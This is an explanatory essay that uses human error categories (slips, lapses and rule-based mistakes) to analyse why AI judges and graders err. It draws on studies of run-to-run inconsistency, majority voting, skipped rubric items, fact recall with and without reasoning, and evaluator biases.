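Repeating a run is a cleaner test, because the answer, the question and the instructions stay the same. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token and so give the same verdict every time.

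Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on the same material. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs of chatbot conversations it compared. Scores also vary between runs: in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), each of 12 judges scored every answer ten times, and one score in five, often more, differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer.

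The instability is concentrated in certain questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that question. But on the median question the rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the judges' average rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the changes in verdict may reflect a preference for one position.

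Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, kept the inputs identical, set the temperature to zero, and still saw verdicts change. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every comparison from two leaderboards ten times, with flip rates of 4.9% and 5.3%. Among the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the flip rate was about 40%, which implies that its verdict changed on roughly one comparison in eight. On one of the leaderboards, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%.

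Ayyagari suspects the cloud service that runs the models, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. The service processes many requests together, and tiny rounding differences that depend on how it groups them could tip a close decision. If this is correct, these flips have little in common with a bus driver's habit, except that the judge usually decides otherwise.

Newer models have since overtaken all of these judges, so the exact rates may not hold today. They also aren't slip rates, because Yagubyan picked pairs of good answers, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, and a judge that switches between two equally good answers has arguably made no error. A judge may also guess differently each time because it lacks the knowledge to tell which answer is right, which isn't a slip either.

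A judge can also be steady and wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3% over three evaluations, yet its scores for mathematics had a correlation of only 0.03 with human ratings. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated themselves almost perfectly while strongly favoring one position. (This is Justin Norman, not the psychologist who defined slips.)

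### Slips as variance, mistakes as bias

Statisticians distinguish bias, the distance between a judge's average verdict and the truth, from variance, which measures how widely its verdicts scatter around their own average. Slips come and go, so they should show up mostly as variance, while mistakes persist and should show up mostly as bias.

The calculation is simple for a two-way verdict. Suppose that a student's solution is wrong. Write 1 for the verdict "incorrect" and 0 for "correct", and let p be the share of runs in which the judge gets it right. The truth is 1 and the average verdict is p. The squared error is 0 in a right run and 1 in a wrong run, so its average is 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

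1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

Here (1 − p)² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance, so variance makes up a fraction p of the total error. That fraction is 80% for a judge that is right in 80% of runs, 40% for one that is right in 40%, and zero for one that is always wrong.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call this share "error-incoherence" in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They measured it in models answering questions and writing code, using a related formula based on probabilities for the multiple-choice tests. The models they tested included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and they generally ran each question at least 30 times.

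Variance made up more of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, but the same thing happened within single questions. When the researchers split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length, the longer runs were much less consistent in their errors than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the share of variance. How long a model happens to reason is therefore distinct from how long a developer allows it to reason. An unusually long run may be a sign that the model is struggling, so such runs don't show that a bigger budget causes slips.

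Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions variance accounted for a smaller share of the remaining error. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Bias fell faster than variance on those questions. If the same is true of grading, a larger evaluator will make fewer errors on hard material, but a larger share of them may not recur on a second run.

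Variance is only a rough proxy for slips. On two of the tests, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run, so some of the variance came from the input. Guesses also add variance. According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, it is a myth that human errors are random, because certain situations repeatedly lead different people to make the same error. If a prompt has a similar effect on a judge, the judge might make the same slip in every run, and the calculation would count it as bias.

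### What a majority vote can fix

If a judge's slips are departures from what it usually does, a developer can remove many of them by running it several times and taking the majority verdict. Suppose that five runs are independent and each is right with probability p. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, which has probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This comes to about 0.94 at p = 0.8, but about 0.32 at p = 0.4, which is worse than a single run.

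| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs therefore corrects slips but reinforces mistakes. A physics grader that writes the wrong word in one run out of five will almost always be right after eleven votes. If it instead misapplies the falling-stone formula in six runs out of ten, every extra pair of votes makes the final verdict less likely to be right. Voting doesn't improve the accuracy of a judge that is guessing between two verdicts.

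A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether taking a majority vote over repeated judgments will help. If a judge has an 80% chance of being right on each answer, a majority of five independent votes raises its accuracy to 94%. If it is always right on 80% of answers and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 80% however many votes are taken.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's results suggest that real judges can be close to this all-or-nothing case. When Qwen3 checked whether summaries were faithful to their sources, its accuracy in a single run was 79.4%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries. If every summary had been equally hard and every run independent, a majority vote of three runs would have reached about 89%, but it reached 80.6%. The judge evidently repeated most of its errors from run to run. Turning off random sampling gave 79.2%, so the verdicts became repeatable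 but no more accurate.

Hägele and colleagues saw the same limit when they averaged o4-mini's answers to hard science questions. Variance fell in proportion to one over the number of runs, as theory predicts, but bias did not change. Voting among different models can do better, but only to the extent that the models make different errors. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as part of their reliability.

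The number of trials needed for a majority vote also varies. In Yagubyan's test, the majority needed 11 trials on average to match the judge's 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. The 15 least stable questions needed 15 trials to reach even 90%. The 50-trial verdict comes from the same judge and may itself be wrong.

### Whether a model notices its own slips

Voting requires several judgments for each verdict, and a judge that caught its own slips would need it less. Norman argued in 1981 that catching a slip takes a monitor that is separate from whatever carries out the action and compares the action with the intention. In one of his examples, a speaker who meant table tennis said "badminton". When the listener asked "What?", the speaker said "badminton" again, and noticed the slip only after the listener repeated the word.

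Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar pattern in language models. Tsui planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply. Other tests used errors in longer mathematical solutions. Because the error and its context were the same in both conditions, a model that corrected only the user's version must have had the knowledge to correct its own.

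Tsui's "blind spot" is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. At that average, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own replies. Tsui traces the difference to training data, where words such as "wait" and "hold on" are rare for ordinary chat models but common for reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of the kind used for reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%.

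A model might not make the planted errors itself. Tsui therefore also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. The share they knew enough to catch is at least this large, because a model can miss an error that it has the knowledge to correct. Even so, presenting the errors as the user's helped the models catch only a small share of them.

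Tsui's models were solving problems rather than grading, but an evaluator that checks its own work faces the same difficulty. If it rereads its assessment within the same line of reasoning, it continues from text that already contains the error. A judge without reasoning training will often leave the error in place unless something prompts it to recheck, while a reasoning judge has a better chance of catching it. Either kind of judge needs room to correct itself, and the physics grader has none if its output ends with the verdict "correct", which contradicts its own calculation.

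A fresh run does not have the earlier slip in its context, so it would have to make the same slip again to reach the same wrong verdict. It still has the same rules and gaps in knowledge. A developer can also give the whole assessment to a new run as someone else's work, much as Norman's listener repeated "badminton" to the speaker. Tsui suggests that systems of several models could benefit in this way. However, each of Tsui's test cases contained an error, so the experiment cannot show how often a second look would lead a judge to change a correct verdict.

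## Lapses: a step or fact that was available but not recalled

The physics grader that lapsed had planned to check whether the student's energy equation left anything out, but gave its verdict without doing so. A slightly different grader checks the equation for missing terms but overlooks the ball's spin, even though it would readily answer, if asked, that a rolling ball has rotational energy. Both graders have what they need to reach the right verdict, but the first leaves out a step and the second fails to recall a fact.

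### Two kinds of forgetting

Only the skipped step is a lapse in Reason's sense, because it is the only case where part of a plan was left out. In people, such omissions are fairly clearly linked to memory. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, which advises clinical staff on safety checklists, links them to distraction, exhaustion and the natural limits of memory, such as when someone must pass on a long list of data fields. A review of research on patients, *Mild cognitive impairment history and current procedures in low- and middle-income countries*, separates omitted steps from steps done wrongly. Only the omissions are associated with a general shortage of mental resources, and some studies also link them to memory impairment.

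The nearest human equivalent of the second grader is someone with a name on the tip of their tongue, who is sure they know it but cannot produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and note that people often recover a missing word by thinking of related things or retracing where they learned it.

Calling this a lapse stretches the term in two ways. Nothing has dropped out of the plan, since the person is still trying to name the actor or the song. They also know that something is missing and keep looking, whereas a nurse who forgets a dose does not. Language models resemble the nurse here. In the tests that Calderon and colleagues ran, fewer than 5% of responses were partial, unattempted or impossible to verify, so the models nearly always committed themselves to an answer. (The prompts did ask for a bare answer, which left little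 room to admit a blank.)

Stretching the category is still useful for predicting what more deliberation will do. In both cases the grader already has the missing item and a cue can bring it back, whereas a grader that never learned about rotational energy has to get the fact from outside. But the two cases need different cues. A note to check the equation for missing terms would correct the first grader's error but not the second's, so it helps to call the first a skipped step and the second a recall failure.

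### Skipped checks in long rubrics

Checklists are the standard remedy for human omissions, and people usually work through them item by item. Developers, however, often give an AI evaluator the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for a verdict on every item. If the evaluator skips a check, the output doesn't show it, because the evaluator still gives a verdict for that item.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews research showing that models tend to leave things out when they follow long lists of instructions. In one experiment, 20 models had to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them, and at high counts most errors were omissions. In another experiment, requirements accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns, and repeating them all at the end raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points on average.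 The repetition added no information, so models must have been able to meet many of the requirements they had dropped. This is what we would expect from lapses, although these models were writing rather than grading.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of grading with a rubric. Judges marked either one item per call or the whole checklist in a single pass, and either gave a verdict directly or wrote their reasons first. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied items and its accuracy on unsatisfied items.

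| Judge | One item per call | Whole checklist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 75.5% | 63.4% | 12.1 points |
| GPT-4.1, reasons first | 82.2% | 70.4% | 11.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 69.0% | 61.0% | 8.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasons first | 77.4% | 69.9% | 7.5 points |

Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to miss items when it has many to verify at once. But having the judge write its reasons first barely narrowed the gap between judging the whole checklist at once and judging one item at a time. If reasoning helped mainly by recovering skipped items, it should have helped far more with the whole checklist, since a judge with only one item has none to skip. Most of the benefit of reasoning must have come from something else.

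The measured gap is probably too large, because the test set favors items that cause trouble in a whole checklist. To build it, Pan and colleagues had four models mark whole checklists and discarded every item on which all four agreed. They then took the easier labels from the remaining items on which all four agreed when marking one item at a time.

Human labels avoid this problem, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* used them to test six judges on batches of rubric items. On coding agents' work records, which averaged 49,000 tokens, putting four or five items in one call lowered every judge's score, often by ten points or more. On research reports of about 7,000 tokens, the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling. The evidence in a coding record is scattered across tool calls, edits, failures and repairs, so each extra item requires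 another search through the same long text. Length alone does not explain the difference, since *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the outputs in six datasets by length and did not find that longer ones are generally harder to judge.

Splitting a short list of criteria into separate calls can make judges perform worse. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), twelve judges rated answers on criteria such as truthfulness, safety and relevance. When they also had to write reasons, they scored 3.0 points lower with one criterion per call than with all the criteria together. A judge has little to forget when the criteria are few and broad, and seeing them together may help it distinguish them.

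*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a clear case of a judge losing track. GPT-4o judged whether answers followed every instruction on a list, and a program checked the same answers exactly. With five instructions, the program passed 57.4% of the answers and GPT-4o passed 81.5%. With ten, the program passed 21.3% and GPT-4o passed 65.7%.

But the longer list also produced many more bad answers that the judge could wrongly pass. Even if GPT-4o passed every good answer, it must have passed a similar share of the bad ones with each list, about 57% with five instructions and about 56% with ten. Bad answers to ten instructions probably broke more of them and should have been easier to catch, so the longer list may still have made the judge worse at catching bad answers. However, many of the instructions concerned length, letter case or punctuation,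 and GPT-4o may have checked those but got them wrong.

Giving each rubric item its own call and seeing which errors remain is a better test for lapses than repeating the run. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), judges gave fairly stable labels over three runs to about 100 rubric items in a single prompt, but this doesn't rule out lapses, because a judge that skips the same items every time is also stable.

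Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a version of this test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. A decision model is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They took the most confident errors of one such model, Jev, and checked how language model judges had scored the same items when given one criterion at a time. The judges gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Because the judges saw one criterion at a time, they could overlook part of a criterion but could not skip one entirely. Many of these errors probably have another cause, such as an unwritten convention that the human raters followed.

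Some omissions do not come from forgetting. *Beyond Facts* (2025), a study of models that ignore part of a query, found that they often acknowledge that their answer falls short of the request but give it anyway. A judge that notes that it has not checked the citations but still passes the report has accepted a lower standard, so its error is not a lapse and is closer to a mistake.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

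A wrong answer to a factual question does not show whether the model lacks the fact or failed to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to distinguish these cases. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact.

Two of the ten questions test storage by recreating the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the first question, the model is given the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name would appear and has to continue it. The second keeps the passage but replaces its last sentence with a direct question. Reasoning is turned off for both so that the model cannot work out the answer.

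Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and the other two reverse this by asking which band Paterson formed with the three others. Models answer these four questions with reasoning off and then with it on. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

Each model answers each question eight times. If g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that are correct, the two definitions are:

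- The model has stored the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two storage questions.
- The model knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions.

Combining the tests gives five profiles:

| Profile | Stored | Known with reasoning off | Known with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Usually |
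| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. With reasoning off, such models still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them (Calderon and colleagues report both 25–33% and 26–34%). With reasoning on, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Size mostly helped with storage. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

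Gemini 3 Pro had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but it recalled them much less often. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

The two definitions make recall failures look more common than an ordinary user would find them. A fact counts as stored if the model gets one storage question right, but as unknown if it gets any of the four recall questions wrong. For 40% to 50% of the facts that larger models did not know, the models failed only on the reverse questions, so they could still name the bassist when asked for the bassist. The passage in the storage test may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that the passage gives away.

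Among models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. Recalling these facts takes no chain of inference, so reasoning seems mainly to have helped the models recall what they had already stored. However, a few facts that models knew with reasoning off became unknown with it on.

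Asking an ordinary chat model to think step by step is a poor substitute. With this prompt, three of the Gemma 3 models more often answered correctly at least once in eight tries, but they were correct less consistently. Consistency matters more for an evaluator that issues a single verdict.

### How reasoning brings a fact back

Reasoning helps with questions like who played bass, which is odd because there is nothing to reason about. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, so each model had the same stored knowledge in both conditions. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, up to 100 times per question.

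Reasoning raised the chance of at least one correct answer at every number of attempts, for all three models on both sets. In some cases the chance nearly doubled. Questions labeled as needing several steps did not benefit detectably more than simple ones.

The follow-up experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Printing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra length must have contributed to the gain. A model performs more computation with each token it processes, and it can apparently use that computation to recall facts even when the text is meaningless.

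On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched real reasoning over many attempts.

The rest of the gain came from the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that restated the question or gave the answer away, and gave the list to the same model with reasoning off. The model did considerably better with this list than with filler of the same length, and recovered most of the gain from reasoning. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name, but it correctly named Birendra when given a list of the earlier kings. People do something similar when they retrace a train of thought to recover a word.

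A model can also invent the facts it uses as cues. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check every fact extracted from the reasoning texts. On SimpleQA-Verified, texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for texts with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce both invented facts and wrong answers. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared texts for the same question. Even this comparison shows only a correlation, because the researchers did not insert the false facts themselves, and another problem in the same run may have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer.

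### Recognition and recall in grading

All these models were answering questions. A grader is given a candidate answer, which can change the task from recalling a fact to recognizing one.

Recognition is often easier than recall for models, as it is for people. With reasoning off, 12 of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the stored facts in the direct form and 74% in reverse. In multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

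How much this helps a grader depends on what it is shown. Suppose the question is who played bass, and a grader making a pairwise comparison sees Bobby Paterson in one answer and James Grant in the other. The correct name is in front of the grader, as in multiple choice, so if it has stored the fact, it has a good chance of recognizing the name without much deliberation.

Correctness grading is less symmetrical because the grader sees only one answer. It has the right name as a cue only if that answer is Paterson. If the answer is Grant, the grader has to recall Paterson, or some other fact that rules Grant out, such as that Grant was the band's singer and guitarist. It also lacks the guarantee, which multiple choice provides, that one of the options is right. A grader that relies on recognition should therefore be better at confirming right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and extra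 deliberation should help it most with the wrong ones.

The physics solution is even harder to grade because its error is an omission. A wrong name shows the grader what to check. The terms in the student's mgh = ½mv² are all correct, but one is missing, and only the word "rolls" in the question suggests rotation. Working through related facts about rolling bodies might supply the cue, as the list of kings did. A false claim in a student's answer could instead make the grader's recall less accurate, as invented facts seem to do, although Gekhman and colleagues studied only facts that the model had produced itself.

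These predictions are inferences from question answering, and no published experiment appears to have tested them on graders. Researchers could test them fairly simply by using WikiProfile to find which facts a model has and hasn't stored, then having the model grade right and wrong answers about those facts with reasoning on and off. If recall failures explain many wrong verdicts, reasoning should correct far more of them for facts the model has stored than for facts it hasn't.

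A common practice is for a judge to write its own reference answer before it looks at the candidates, which requires it to recall the answer instead of recognizing it. A judge that would have recognized Paterson may write down Grant and then mark the correct answer wrong. The common diagnostic test of asking an evaluator to solve the problem itself has the same weakness, because a model that fails it may still recognize the right answer.

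A grader fails to recognize an error when it has learned the same error as the student. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to clinical text by another GPT model because neither can reliably identify the errors in it. The grader accepts the false statement because it looks familiar. This is not a lapse, since the grader has not forgotten anything, and a longer search of its memory may only turn up the same error.

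## Rule-based mistakes: a familiar rule used in the wrong case

The physics grader carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was to use the falling-stone formula on a rolling ball, where that rule fails.

### How one rule wins out over another

Reason draws on a theory of learning that the computer scientist John Holland and three colleagues published in 1986 to explain such mistakes. According to Holyoak (1989), the theory holds that rules can complement each other or compete to control behavior, and that feedback on their results strengthens or weakens them.

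When several rules match a situation, those that have worked before are more likely to be used, as are those that describe the situation more specifically. Over time this produces a "default hierarchy", in which a general rule handles ordinary cases and more specific rules override it in exceptional ones.

Past success and specificity can favor different rules. Suppose the physics grader has the falling-stone rule and a narrower rule for rolling bodies, and each rule's bid is its strength multiplied by the number of features it matches. The falling-stone rule matches two features, since the ball starts from rest and drops through a height. The rolling rule matches those two and the rolling. If the rules are equally strong, the grader applies the rolling rule, but it applies the falling-stone rule if that rule is more than one and a half times as strong. Textbooks contain far more falling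 and sliding objects than rolling ones, so the falling-stone rule could easily be that much stronger.

In the physics problem, "from rest" is a sign for the falling-stone rule. The word "rolls" is what Reason calls a countersign, a feature that shows a rule does not apply. A strong-but-wrong rule is used despite the countersign, and the Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* describes such errors as very hard to overcome.

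### Good rules misapplied and bad rules

A rule-based mistake can come from applying a good rule in the wrong case. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives the example of a family doctor who sees a child with a fever during a flu epidemic and fails to recognize meningitis. Flu is usually the right diagnosis for such a child, but the doctor missed the signs against it. The rule itself can also be bad, as in the book's example of a technician who, while rewiring a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster, had a habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. Other mistakes come from failing to apply a good rule, such as a standard procedure.

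The University of New Mexico course lists finer divisions from Reason's 1990 book. A person may misapply a good rule because they meet its first exception, because they miss a sign that it doesn't apply amid too much information, or simply because the rule is so strong. A bad rule may rest on a faulty understanding of the situation or call for an action that is wrong, clumsy or inadvisable.

Extra time should help more with a misapplied good rule than with a bad one. If the child has a stiff neck, a doctor who takes a second look may notice it and reconsider. But a technician who rechecks the bent wires sees nothing wrong, because that is how the job is usually done.

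### Whether doctors know that something is wrong

According to Reason, people make slips when they know what they are doing, rule-based mistakes when they only think they know, and knowledge-based mistakes when they are unsure. A doctor making a rule-based mistake therefore knows that the patient has a problem but sees nothing wrong with the treatment. In a passage reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason writes that mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods" and that people may dispute them even after someone detects them.

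The laboratory study *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* shows how this can happen. Participants learned two rules in a fixed order. The second was valid only when the first did not apply, and nothing on the screen told them which to use. In 76% of the errors on trials that called for the first rule, the participant had applied the second one correctly. The researchers link this pattern to errors that participants failed to detect. Such errors may be hard to notice because the wrong rule, applied correctly, still gives a tidy answer.

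Studies of junior doctors disagree about how common rule-based mistakes are. In *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, these mistakes were the main type of error when doctors had to set priorities or use hospital systems. For example, some doctors decided to order an electrocardiogram before checking that the patient's airway was clear. Treatment errors, such as choosing the wrong antibiotic or the wrong flow rate for intravenous fluid, were also often rule-based. Errors in hands-on procedures were mostly slips and lapses, such as leaving a tourniquet on the patient's arm.

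In *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*, by contrast, rule-based mistakes were the least common type among the 105 prescribing errors that 34 junior doctors described, and slips were the most common. But the study relied on the doctors' own reports, and doctors can't report mistakes they never discovered. Such a study will probably undercount rule-based mistakes in particular. Some errors also fit more than one category, as *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* notes.

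### Evaluator biases as rules

AI evaluators have known biases that look like strong-but-wrong rules. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists a dozen or so, including preferences for answers that are longer, that cite authorities, that most people are said to prefer, or that appear in a particular position. Earlier work reviewed in *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges also tend to favor answers without hedges such as "probably".

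Most of these preferences could come from rules that usually work, although how models acquired them is a matter of conjecture:

| What the judge favors | Why it might usually work | Countersign |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | A complete answer often needs more detail | The extra text repeats itself |
| The answer with an authority behind it | Experts are usually right about their subject | A calculation contradicts the expert |
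| The confident answer | People who know tend to hedge less | The confident claim is false |
| The supposedly popular answer | Majorities are often right | Nothing supports the claim of a majority |
| The answer in a particular position | It doesn't, because position says nothing about quality | The choice changes when the answers swap places |

An evaluator that favors an answer because of its position may be applying a rule that works in another setting. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's models favored the later of two answers. They suggest that these models learned from texts in which the conclusion follows the reasoning, so whatever comes later looks more considered. To test this, they put the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the preference for the later one grew. In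 a chain of reasoning, the text after "wait" often does correct the text before it, but the word is no evidence that the second of two answers by different writers is better.

### Whether reasoning weakens the biases

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested one small model, Qwen 3 4B, with its reasoning mode off and on. They took 1,000 samples from RewardBench, made one irrelevant change at a time and measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

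| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Make the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Add a sentence about one assistant's volunteer work | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Name one answer's writer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |

On average, reasoning made the judge more consistent under every change. When the answers swapped places, consistency on mathematics and coding questions rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, while on ordinary chat questions it stayed at 95.3%. Accuracy on mathematics and coding rose by almost the same amount, from 77.1% to 96.1%. A judge that can work out which answer is right will pick it in either position, so reasoning may have reduced the bias mainly by helping the judge identify the right answer. This fits Reason's view that people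 fall back on a familiar response when they lack what they need to choose the right one.

The errors that reasoning removed were mostly stable. When Jayarao and colleagues combined three quick verdicts from the same model, accuracy rose by no more than 1.6 points in any category. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 19 points on the harder chat questions, and by about the same amount on the mathematics and coding questions. If slips had caused most of the errors, combining several verdicts should have removed more of them.

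On safety questions, a written rubric helped more than reasoning did. The quick judge scored 84.2%, the reasoning judge 87.7%, and the quick judge with a rubric 95.3%. The rubric spelled out what a good refusal looks like and penalized refusing harmless requests. These are matters of policy, and a judge that has never seen the policy can't work it out by thinking longer. (The smallest model in the study, with 0.6 billion parameters, did slightly worse with the rubric, so a judge also has to be able to use the rule.)

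Wang and colleagues compared pairs of related models instead of switching one model's reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary chat model from the same family. In one test, both answered multiple-choice questions with ten options while a made-up authority endorsed a wrong one. The figures show accuracy before and after the endorsement:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
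|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% to 33% | 94% to 91% |
| Chemistry | 51% to 20% | 91% to 78% |
| History | 67% to 49% | 69% to 52% |
| Psychology | 78% to 66% | 82% to 70% |

The reasoning model lost much less accuracy than the chat model in mathematics and chemistry, but about as much in history and psychology. In mathematics, a model that reasons can calculate an answer that conflicts with the expert's. This conflict is a countersign, a cue that the usual rule may not apply. A history question usually involves no calculation, so if the model isn't sure of a date, the expert's word may be the best evidence it has.

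DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in chemistry before any manipulation was 91% in this test but 76% in a parallel test with a claimed majority, so only large differences in this comparison are informative. A second pair of models gave a less encouraging result. A version of Llama 3.3 trained on R1's reasoning lost 32 points in history and 26 in psychology, while the ordinary Llama 3.3 lost 17 and 6.

Reasoning also gave limited protection on questions of preference. On one set of answer pairs, a false claim that most people preferred the worse answer lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 73% to 37%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 70% to 25%, but GPT-4o, which has no trained reasoning mode, fell only from 76% to 65%. Wang and colleagues read the reasoning texts and found that the models began with their own assessment, considered the majority's supposed view, and then gradually changed their criteria until their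 assessment matched it, so further reasoning strengthened the case for the wrong answer.

### Grading against a deliberately wrong reference answer

Lee and colleagues tested the rule of marking false answers as incorrect, which most graders would need. They told 13 judges to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the false answer and reject the true one.

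In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the false one is Bing Russell. The judge grades a sentence naming Bing Russell, which exactly matches the false reference. This is easier than most grading, since the judge only has to compare two names.

The false references came in two main forms. In a random swap, the researchers used the answer to another question in the same data set, matched by type, such as a person for a person or a number for a number. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with what the judges believed.

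For each question, the judge graded both the true answer and the one that matched the false reference. Accuracy is the average over the two, so a judge that gives the same verdict every time scores 50%. The results below are for random swaps on SciQ, a set of school science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts the answer that matches the false reference | Accepts the true answer |
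|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

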